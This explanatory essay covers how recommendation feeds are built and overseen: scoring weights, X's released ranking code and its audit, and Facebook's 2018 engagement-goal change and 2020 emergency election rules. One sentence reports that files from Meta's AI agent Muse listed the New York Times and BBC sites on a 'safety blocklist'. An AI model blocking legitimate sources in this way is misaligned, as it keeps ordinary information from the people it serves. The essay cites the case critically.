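# Human oversight and control of automated recommendation and content-delivery systems

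## How a feed is assembled and where people act on it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Social networks use recommender systems to fill the feed, the ordered stream of items a user sees on opening the service. Shops use them to pick products, video services to pick films, and news apps to pick stories. The first large and widely known recommender system appeared at Amazon in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000, according to Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Social media companies made recommender systems central only in the 2010s. A recommender system's operator is the company that runs it, together with the people inside the company who can change the system.

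Recommendation systems do almost all their work without a person looking. LinkedIn has 1.2 billion members, and its feed must answer tens of thousands of requests a second, scoring hundreds of candidate posts for each within a few hundred milliseconds, as Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). That works out at millions of scores a second. Yet people at LinkedIn chose which responses the software predicts and which measures of success it has to improve. How much control those choices give people depends on where in the process they can intervene.

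### One request, step by step

When a user opens Explore, Instagram's page for discovering new posts, there are billions of items to choose from, too many to score in the time available, so the system first gathers candidates. In an engineering post, Meta (2023) describes several sources that each fetch hundreds of items. Some sources are as simple as a list of trending posts. More elaborate ones use a pair of neural networks, a design that engineers call "two towers". One network turns the user into a list of numbers, the other turns each item into a list of the same length, and training moves a user's list close to the lists of items she has engaged with. The system then fetches the items whose lists are closest to hers.

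An item's numbers do not depend on who is looking, so Meta can compute them once a day and store them. Gathering items this way takes little computation, but the results are rough because neither network can use facts about the user and the item together, such as how often the user has liked the same author's posts. Those facts are usually the most informative.

Filters remove items the user should not see. According to the description X (2026) published with its source code, one set of filters on X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing muted words. Another set runs after scoring and removes deleted posts, spam and gore. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) describe moderation as the first stage of the pipeline and note that it typically removes the same items for everyone, while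 the later stages differ from person to person.

Models then predict how the user will respond to each candidate. On Explore, a light model cuts thousands of candidates to the best hundred, and a heavier model estimates how likely the user is to click, like or ask to see less of each one. LinkedIn's model uses up to 1,000 of the posts a member was most recently shown, and how she responded to each, to estimate the probability of every action it tracks: lingering on the post past a set time, liking, commenting and sharing. X's model predicts fifteen actions, four of them negative (marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting).

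A company presumably cares about revenue, contented users or some civic aim, but its software predicts engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains that the company's broader goals don't help to choose between two posts at a given moment, because nobody can trace one such choice to its long-run effect. Engagement gives the software feedback on every post, so operators use it in place of the goals they cannot measure post by post.

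A formula then combines the predictions into one score per item, and the system sorts the items by score. Because the system scores each item separately, the top of the list may hold six posts by one author, so operators use rules to re-order the list and break up such runs. Meta gives the example of a rule against showing items from the same author in sequence, and YouTube has tried capping how many similar videos may appear in a given stretch.

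Services beyond social media also use this sequence of retrieval and ranking. *DRanker* (2026) describes it for the Disney+ homepage, and *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it for Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. The best-known departure is at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents a single generative model that produces the videos to show, guided by a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output. Even this system has returned to generating candidates and then ranking them. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports an online test in which showing OneRec's own top picks raised time in the app by only 0.01% over the older pipeline, while letting the reward model choose among 512 candidates raised it by 0.54%.

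### The score

The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

The sum includes every action the model predicts. The operator sets a weight for each action, a number that determines how much the prediction counts. Actions that signal dislike get negative weights. Meta and X both publish the formula in this form.

In an invented example, a soup recipe and a complaint about parking charges compete for the top of one reader's feed. The reader is more likely to "like" the recipe and more likely to reply to the complaint. The weights given to these actions are invented too, because X's published description lists which actions count for or against a post but gives no numbers.

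| | Weight | Recipe | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a reply | 2, later 10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Probability of "not interested" | −4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score with replies at 2 | | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Score with replies at 10 | | 0.26 | 0.53 |

With a weight of 2 on replies, the recipe scores 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.18, well ahead of the complaint. Somebody at the company then decides that conversation matters more and raises the weight to 10. The complaint's score rises to 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.53, which puts it first. The order flips once the weight passes 4.6, even though the posts, the reader and every prediction about her stay the same.

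A second reader never replies to anything, so his reply probability is zero for both posts. For him the recipe scores 0.16 and the other post −0.07, whatever the weight on replies. A change to the weight applies to everyone, but its effect on each person's feed depends on that person's predicted behaviour. An engineer can predict the average effect from a test but cannot see what the change does to a particular reader.

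Thorburn and colleagues point out that a company may have to change a weight merely because the screen design has changed. If designers enlarge the "like" button, for example, more people press it, and each like is weaker evidence of what they value. Some operators set weights separately for each user. Others use software to search for the weights that do best on one overriding measure, such as how many users come back.

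Operators usually add terms to the engagement formula for the chance that an item is clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) borrows the name "core" ranking algorithm for the engagement part and calls the version with the extra terms "full". In an example he takes from Thorburn and colleagues, a share counts for 10 and clickbait for −10, so a post certain to be clickbait loses as much as a certain share would earn it. Setting that penalty requires human judgment, just as setting the weight on replies does.

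### The feedback loop

Users' actions on the finished feed become training data for the next model. LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily on new interactions, Meta said in 2023 that it could retrain Explore's models every hour, and Disney+ retrains several times a week. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

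That record is skewed because the previous model helped to produce it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how small distortions compound as the feedback loop repeats. A user can respond only to what the system showed her, so if she didn't click on an item, it may mean only that she never saw it. Items near the top draw attention because of their position. Creators watch what does well and make more of it.

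In the invented example, raising the weight on replies would show complaints to more people, who would add more replies to them, and the next model would train on those replies. Resetting the weight to 2 a month later would restore the formula immediately, but the data would take longer to recover.

People can also act on the loop by choosing its training data. LinkedIn's engineers keep only a random tenth of the cases in which a member saw a post and did not click, and this choice affects every prediction the model later makes.

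### Three levels of intervention

Human decisions enter this machinery at three levels. They differ in how often people make them and in how much one decision moves.

A design-level intervention is a decision about the system's goal, weights or training data, and it affects every item. Such decisions are frequent. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that Instagram runs more than 1,000 models and that launches rose from a few a week to more than ten. Most of these launches concern one part of the app, such as the order of comments or the row of Stories, but each affects everything the model ranks in that part.

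Software has begun to take over some of this work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at YouTube that write changes to the ranking models, test them on live traffic and rank the results. The agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten by hand. Engineers supply the first idea and review the final measurements. One change that YouTube launched rewrote the reward, the definition of success that the ranking model trains on, by adding a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site.

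At Google Discover, any change to a model makes the old weights obsolete, and agents now search for the new ones. Engineers at Taobao, the Chinese shopping service, used to tune one set of pipeline settings for all users of a given page. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model that instead picks settings for each user. The engineers let it move a weight by at most 0.30 from its default and change the number of candidates from any one source by at most 20%. A master switch returns all users to the standard settings at once.

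This kind of delegation predates YouTube's agents. By 2023 Explore had hundreds of adjustable settings, and Meta's engineers could let an optimisation program search for the best values for some of them after specifying which measure to raise and which measures must not fall. YouTube's agents choose values and also write the logic that uses them. In both cases, people still decide what counts as success and what damage to tolerate. That decision has more influence than the choice of any one weight, and is harder for outsiders to see.

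A rule-level intervention filters, promotes or demotes a whole class of items or accounts. Someone writes the rule once, and software applies it to every request. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a page for users, says, for example, that the pool of candidates may include public photos and videos that follow the company's quality and integrity rules. The engineering accounts from Meta, Google and LinkedIn give counts of models and experiments but not the rate of new rules, so the frequency of rule-making is much harder to estimate than that of launches.

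A small change to a ranking rule can also have a large effect. Demotion means lowering an item's place in the ranking without removing it. In an essay, Narayanan simulates a post spreading through a network and reduces the chance that each user notices it. A 10% cut hardly matters, but a 20% cut reduces the post's reach tenfold because too few people pass it on for the spread to continue. The model is simple and Narayanan does not put weight on the exact figures, but the threshold is a real property of anything that spreads from person to person. An operator who demotes a class of posts "slightly" may therefore not know how much reach those posts will lose.

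An item-level intervention is a decision about one post, video, product or account, such as a moderator removing a video or an editor pinning a story. People almost never make these decisions during a request, because a request lasts only a few hundred milliseconds. The system records the moderator's decision as a deletion or a label, and the filters apply it the next time the item is considered for a feed. A decision about one popular video can affect millions of viewers.

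People can, at least in principle, judge many individual posts, because someone has to look at each post only once to decide whether it may stay. How well reviewers manage this in practice is a separate question. Placing posts in each reader's feed requires many more decisions, because the number grows with posts multiplied by readers. At ten seconds per decision, one person working nonstop would need nearly four months to make a million placements, and LinkedIn makes at least that many per second.

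Both the algorithm and people can therefore be said to decide what appears in a feed. Nobody at the company compared the recipe with the parking complaint for that reader, or could have said beforehand which would come first, but somebody did decide that a reply was worth ten likes. The predictions are a large part of why one post ranked above the other on a given day. A single decision in a meeting may explain why complaints have been doing better than recipes since the spring. Arguments about who controls feeds often go wrong when one side is talking about where a particular post appears and the other is talking about how much a reply counts.

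### Oversight, and who seeks control

Human oversight means people watching an automated system with the information, time and authority to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. An engineer who raises the weight on replies to bring users back has intervened in the ranking, but this is not oversight under that definition because the purpose was not to reduce risk.

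A feed can therefore also be under oversight even if no person approves its contents. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer, by definition, stands outside the decision chain, prepared and in a position to intervene, and is not needed for each decision. Someone who approves every output without judging it is part of the chain and does not provide oversight.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, emphasises timing more. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. It warns that adding a person does little if they lack the authority or time to overrule the machine. The EDPS has in mind decisions such as welfare claims and hiring, which can wait for an official in a way that a feed request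 cannot. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by separating real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor a system's aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign it, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Oversight of feeds relies almost entirely on the systemic and compliance kinds.

Oversight then depends on what the people in charge monitor. Instagram's engineers receive automatic alerts when a model becomes "unstable". Meta defines stability by how accurate the model's predictions are, based on whether people click about as often as predicted and how well the model separates posts they will act on from posts they won't. These checks catch broken models, including some whose faults had gone unnoticed, but they don't measure the quality of the posts. A model that correctly predicts many replies to an abusive post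 would still count as stable.

The operator, the user and the state may each seek control over a feed. The operator can act at all three levels. The user can block accounts, mute words or press "Not Interested". On Explore, the user can also name kinds of content to see more or less of, through a feature that Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* calls "Tune Your Algorithm". These choices shape that user's own feed but don't change the weights the operator has set for everyone. The state normally has no access to the weights either. It influences the operator through laws that require or forbid certain designs, regulators who can ask for records, and the courts.

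## What released source code shows about human choices

Source code can show the numbers people set to determine what a feed rewards, which outsiders otherwise have to infer from the feed itself. X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, first in March 2023 under its old name, Twitter, and most recently in August 2026. How much readers learn depends on which files the company releases, and its selection has varied a good deal.

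### From March 2023 to August 2026

Twitter's March 2023 release covered most stages of the feed and included a short file of weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives these weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. Some early readers saw a higher reply weight. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, counts a reply as 27 retweets and a reply that the post's author responds to as 75. Twitter may have halved the reply weight between these readings, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the company had already revised the file once. Nobody outside Twitter could compute a real score, because the company withheld the trained model, many of its settings and the data. Robison (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter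 code is 'completely dishonest'* that critics likened the release to misinformation for this reason.

In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a new code release within a week and another every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). On 20 January X published the code for a rewritten system built around a version of Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. Unlike the release three years earlier, this one left out the weights, which X said was "for security reasons". X also left out the trained model and its training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and said nobody could use it for real oversight.

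The next major release came almost four months later, on 15 May. X added a small trained version of the ranking model that outsiders could run, classifiers for spam and rule-breaking posts, and the code that places advertisements. The weights were still missing, as helloai found in *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

X finally published the numbers on 13 August. The codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account, lists the other additions: the rules that hide posts, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code that trains and runs the full-size model. X supplied artificial data for testing the code but did not release the records of user behaviour that shape the live model.

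### What people still set

X wrote in the documentation for the May release that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". In machine learning, a feature is a fact that engineers choose and feed to a model, such as an author's follower count. The 2023 model used several thousand features. Its successor works mainly from the sequence of posts a user has liked, replied to or shared, and training determines which patterns in that sequence matter. The claim is plausible for the model's inputs, but human judgment also enters after the model has made its predictions, and the August files show how much of that judgment remains.

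The model makes about sixty predictions for each post, and each has a weight. These are the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
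| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights in X's code apply to predictions of what users will do, not to counts of past actions. X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct some users who had divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so on these figures reports subtract less than half as much from the average score as likes add. The 2023 formula also used predictions, although people often describe it as a tally of real likes and replies.

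The developers' comments also make it harder to infer what X values from the weights. According to *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an agency's guide to the August code, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Copying a link has a weight of 20 partly because few people do it, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the score.

Several hand-set rules then adjust the total. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code made with the help of AI, describes how X holds back authors who post a lot. The multiplier for an author's nth post in one batch works out as:

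0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹

The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and no post falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. Another setting, currently 0.65, balances high scores against variety among the top posts. Someone also decided that video clips shorter than ten seconds earn no credit for being watched.

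A separate system determines whether a post may appear at all, and it applies 26 fewer checks when the viewer follows the author. One of its labels for suspected spam is deliberately broad, so it catches more spam but also more innocent posts. X applies this label only to recommendations from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. An author can therefore lose new readers while keeping her usual audience, and her profile doesn't show why. Another label, reserved for emergencies, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. A filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with the country's electoral law.

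X's sentence is therefore accurate at most about what goes into the model. People still write down, as numbers and rules, what the company wants from the model's predictions and which posts it will not recommend.

### The cut in the reply weight

The reply weight fell from 13.5 in the 2023 file to 5 in August 2026, a cut of 63%. Li and Gao rebuilt X's scoring stage and report the average predictions of their model for two groups of posts: those that link to sites on lists of unreliable sources, and those that link to mainstream news. The quote weight also changed. Twitter published none in 2023, so Li and Gao assumed 2, and the 2026 figure is 5. Applying both sets of weights to the average predictions gives these scores:

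| | Post linking to an unreliable site | Post linking to mainstream news |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a reply | 0.238 | 0.282 |
| Probability of a repost | 0.323 | 0.303 |
| Probability of a like | 0.485 | 0.466 |
| Probability of a quote | 0.103 | 0.116 |
| Score with 2023 weights | 3.98 | 4.58 |
| Score with 2026 weights | 2.27 | 2.53 |

For the post in the first column, the reply term drops from 3.21 to 1.19, and the total falls by 43%. But a feed depends only on the order of the scores, and the other post loses 45%. The mainstream post's lead shrinks from 15% to 11% and it stays ahead. (These probabilities are far higher than a real viewer's. In the data behind the study, the average post drew about four replies for every 2,100 views.)

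Li and Gao tested the same change on thousands of posts. They trained a ranking model with the 2023 design on tweets about the 2024 US election, using 18 inputs instead of X's several thousand. Their simulation gave each post an audience in proportion to its score, and they changed only the scoring rule between runs. The 2026 weights barely changed the order of posts, which had a correlation of 0.995 with the old order. There was also no statistically significant change in the balance of exposure between unreliable and mainstream sources.

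Li and Gao then tried 2,083 other combinations of weights, and about three-quarters of them shifted exposure towards the unreliable sources. A different kind of formula, which scales down a post's whole score when the model predicts few replies and quotes, worked better. At a strict setting, it cut the unreliable sources' share of exposure by about 8%. In their view, a weighted sum lets many quick likes and reposts make up for a lack of considered responses, whatever the weights.

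I would put more trust in the narrow result than in the broad one.

The explanation treats a reply as a sign of thought, but many replies on X are insults. Even so, the formula's advantage held up when Li and Gao sorted the actions in three other ways. Their phrase "narrowing the gap" could also mislead, because a post linking to an unreliable site already reached only about a third as many people as one linking to a mainstream site, both in the simulation and on X. The new formula therefore widens an existing difference.

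The test of the 2026 weights covers only four actions, leaving out link-copying, reports and the rest of the August list. It also leaves out a rule for mutual follows. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for their original posts, bringing it to 20, which is higher than the reply weight in 2023.

### Following the code until it stops

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, asked how much an auditor can learn from a release of this kind. A 2025 review of 176 studies that audited algorithms found only one that had inspected source code, and it dealt with news apps. Bekavac and Mayer's audit examines the September 2025 update of Twitter's original code, not the rewritten system.

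That code runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read from end to end, so they started at the finished feed and worked backwards. X's public statements helped them choose which components to inspect, but they did not accept those statements as evidence of what the code does. They checked that the code for the current feed actually calls each component. Then they followed every signal the component uses back to its origin, until the trail ended in readable code or at something X had not released. They call the second kind of ending a dead end, and they graded each component by how much a reader can establish:

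| Grade | What a reader can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The 48-hour limit on a post's age |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in use | The discount for posts from strangers |
| Interface only | That a decision happens, and what comes out | Grok's labels for posts |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

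In one traced case, a paying user writes a reply, and X considers showing it to someone who does not follow him. About 35 sources could supply the post, but settings outside the code determine which of them run. The code does show the age limit. An external model, which X did not release, then predicts 15 responses. The published weights for combining these predictions are all 0.0, so the real values must come from somewhere else. Two multipliers of 0.75, one for strangers' posts and one for replies, reduce the score to 56% of its value, unless X has changed those settings too.

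Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, including both ranking models, the real values of 30 weights, and the instructions and definitions Grok uses to label posts. The components that most affect what people see are the hardest to inspect, and the use of Grok has made this worse. In 2023 Twitter used safety classifiers whose design outsiders could at least study. By 2025 the code could filter posts that Grok labeled as spam or violent, without defining either term. The missing definitions matter because a label's name is poor evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Meta's AI agent Muse in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times and the BBC.

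The paid checkmark shows how a human choice can remain in a system but become harder to see. The March 2023 code multiplied a paying author's score by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the ranking model still takes the author's paid status as an input. The release doesn't show how much that status raises the score, if at all.

Other findings raise questions that cannot be answered from the code alone. Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. The system can also log how many posts of each kind a named viewer received, but this logging is turned off in the published settings. The code includes extra routes into the feed for "evergreen" posts, which are also off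 by default, but it does not show who or what selects those posts.

X's released code also contains 36 references to settings that no longer exist, all in old code that the current feed never runs. Some belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who didn't check whether the code was still in use could have mistaken these filters for evidence that X was suppressing its rivals.

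Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their method can show that a mechanism exists in the released code, but not that X has switched it on, how often it acts or what it does to a feed. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace the code and checked every claim against the files themselves. They recommend, among other things, that X publish the weights it really uses. X had done so in August for its new system, but they did not examine that system, so their count of 13 does not apply to it.

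### What the files leave open

Publishing code does not prove that a company's servers run it. Even an accurate copy goes out of date quickly. Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter's algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet the original repository has received only two substantive updates since its first release.

X can also run several versions at once, so reading the code does not reveal which version produced a particular user's feed. In the 2025 code, settings can differ between experimental groups, and an optional switch randomly varies the weights for each user each day. Some of the August settings for promoting new authors also depend on experimental groups. Another mechanism can withhold a fixed percentage of posts from each viewer as a test, though the published percentage is zero.

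The missing training data matters more as the model makes more of the decisions. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of what else its designers build into it. Two companies running identical code could produce quite different feeds if they trained their models on different records of user behaviour.

The released files do not identify the people who may overrule the system. The 2025 code allows an outside service to replace the ranking weights, and the August code contains the emergency label, but neither shows how often anyone uses these controls. Helloai found no boost for X's owner in the May code, but a setting that X does not publish could still contain one like the boost engineers reportedly gave Musk's posts.

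On 15 July 2026, Musk wrote that X would open its entire codebase "with no exceptions" and invite outside reviewers to check whether it matches the code that runs. FOSS Force's *Elon to Open Source X's Codebase* (2026) reproduces the post. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. On 25 July Musk repeated the promise and set August as the date, but X had still not named auditors or described a procedure, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026).

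The August release kept only part of this promise, because it covered the ranking and filtering of the feed but not everything X runs. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said the aim was to let outsiders audit the ranking code, and that some unnamed researchers saw it before publication. Reading the files does not show whether they match what runs on X's servers, and no reviewer is known to have confirmed that they do.

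X added a tool called "Under the Hood", which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts over the past month. An author whose audience has disappeared can compare this summary with the published rules, but it isn't an independent check because X produces it. Bekavac and Mayer argue that researchers would need the production settings and logs of which mechanisms were active to check independently, and suggest requesting both under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

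## What company records and leaks show about manual intervention

Internal memos, staff messages and court filings sometimes show who ordered a change to a feed and why, which X's source code cannot show. Most of these records come from Facebook. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political misinformation, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the US securities regulator, and her lawyers sent redacted copies to Congress. The evidence on TikTok and Twitter is thinner, and each of the best-known stories about them comes from a single news report.

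### Facebook's change of goal in 2018

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and they posted less of their own content. Staff studied the decline but never found a clear cause. On 11 January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams, which had been trying to help people find relevant content, would now aim for "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Facebook shortened the phrase to MSI.

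Zuckerberg said that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than contact with friends, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on internal documents, found from training videos and memos that the company also wanted to reverse a fall in engagement. The two motives overlapped. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

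According to Metz's CNN report on Haugen's documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and found that who responded to a post mattered more to people than how they responded. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how much each kind of feedback led people to post again, so a comment's value depended partly on how much it kept people posting.

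In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare with no added text 5, and a reply to an event invitation 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment needed only about five different words to count as significant. (Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for event replies as well.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the closeness of the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger could therefore earn 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like. Facebook used the scale to measure whether it was meeting the new goal, and its ranking software ordered each feed to produce as many points as possible.

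Facebook had counted a reaction as worth five likes since 2017, before it introduced MSI, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021). The company took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would suggest (Nieman Lab, 2021), so an "angry" face counted for as much as a "love".

Facebook ran three tests on a subset of users before the launch. A spokeswoman told CNN that the change was not a "sea change", because ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. The change worked by the company's own measures, as the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly rose. But in April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September they had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video.

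In surveys during the summer of 2018, within months of the change, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook executive that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative.

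Facebook's experiments are stronger evidence than the accounts of publishers and parties, which had reasons to blame Facebook. The Polish figure is also a party's estimate of its own conduct. The experiments tested a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that weakening this part for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content. A data scientist had estimated in April 2019 that controls on long reshare chains would cut political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), an NPR report.

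Facebook made the change for politics and health in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Well over a year later, Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement measures had come to outweigh the benefits.

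Facebook first cut the ranking weight of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 staff announced that it would go to zero around 1 October. A planning document from July shows that they had consulted the communications department on whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. Public relations therefore played a part in setting this weight, one of the few whose origin is documented.

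Users and publishers knew the goal from the day Zuckerberg announced it. They learned the point values in the autumn of 2021, from newspapers.

### Emergency rules around the 2020 election

Before the US presidential election of November 2020, Facebook's civic integrity team prepared 63 temporary measures to slow the spread of harmful posts. Staff called them "break the glass" measures. The fullest account of them is a draft memo by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, available from Just Security (2023). It lists start and end dates for 12 of the 63, including these:

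| Measure | On | Off | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts in proportion to the predicted chance that they incite violence | 26 October | 3 December | After the attack, until 25 January |
| Demote posts that match keywords for voter-fraud claims | 5 November | 30 November | 6 to 30 January, for new claims |
| Demote users who repeatedly posted misinformation | 5 November | 3 December | 14 to 29 January |
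| Demote news publishers with low quality scores and promote those with high ones | 7 November | 10 December | 13 January to 16 February |
| Slow the spread of links to new or unknown websites | 9 October | 10 December | No |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Stayed on | |

Of the 12 measures, eight were off by 10 December. Facebook restored seven of those eight after the attack.

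Proportional demotion shows why staff wanted such rules and why executives resisted them. If the software judged a post 10% likely to be hate speech, Facebook cut the post's distribution by 10%. Facebook deleted posts automatically only when its software was right 95% of the time, and one employee wrote that the software caught about 1% of hate speech at that standard. To catch 10%, Facebook would have had to act on batches of posts in which more than three-quarters broke no rule. Deleting those batches would have silenced many people who had done nothing wrong, but demotion reduces each person's reach only slightly, so Facebook could apply it to far more posts.

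After a meeting in April 2020, Zuckerberg limited the strength of this demotion because he was concerned about its effect on meaningful social interactions (MSI). He later allowed it at full strength, but only in emergencies. In October, he also delayed the demotion of low-quality news publishers because he did not want to change people's news sources days before the vote. That demotion started four days after polling. Below him, the public policy department had final approval over the civic integrity team's work.

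A rule could take effect quickly once someone with authority agreed to it. Facebook began demoting likely incitement at half strength on 26 October and moved to full strength three days later. Fortune (2021) reported that on 6 January staff began restoring measures while police were still securing the Capitol, and that managers approved more at emergency meetings that day.

Switching rules off was less orderly. On 8 December an employee noted that three measures had been switched off too early by mistake, including one that froze comments in groups with high rates of hateful and violent speech. The company left all three off, reasoning that the error was "not likely to be obvious" and that reactivating them wasn't worth the risk.

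Groups were the hardest problem for Facebook. The first "Stop the Steal" group, which claimed that Democrats were stealing the election from Donald Trump, gained 361,000 members in the 22 hours before Facebook removed it. The company had no rule against such claims, so it decided ad hoc to remove that one group. By the end of November, about 321 more groups had appeared using the same slogan, and Facebook had acted against 43. About 30% of the invitations to the new groups came from 0.3% of their members.

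Facebook targeted this pattern with an emergency cap on invitations, but the sources disagree about whether the cap stayed in place. According to the NPR report, Facebook lowered it from 100 a day to 30 after the election and kept it. The committee's staff write that Facebook lifted it on 16 December. Their account is more reliable because they had a dated list and a briefing from the company. An internal assessment in February 2021 found that lower caps had reduced accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and the number of groups active each day by 1% to 2%. The growth department asked "urgently" for the removal of every emergency limit on groups.

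Facebook published its account on the day the press reported Haugen's documents on the subject. Rosen (2021), the vice-president responsible, wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company had turned some measures off gradually, as warning signs such as user reports returned to normal, and had left many on until the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one set of steps. A spokesman added that some measures were blunt and also reduced the reach of harmless posts.

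The committee's staff confirm that Facebook's measures of violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels by early December and that some of the rules stayed on. But the company restored most of the withdrawn rules within days of the attack, which suggests that it had come to see the December decision as premature. Haugen attributes the company's reluctance to its pursuit of growth. The memo puts more weight on fear of angering Republican politicians, whose preferred publishers stood to lose most from rules on news quality. The documents support both explanations, but they do not establish whether keeping the rules on would have changed what happened at the Capitol.

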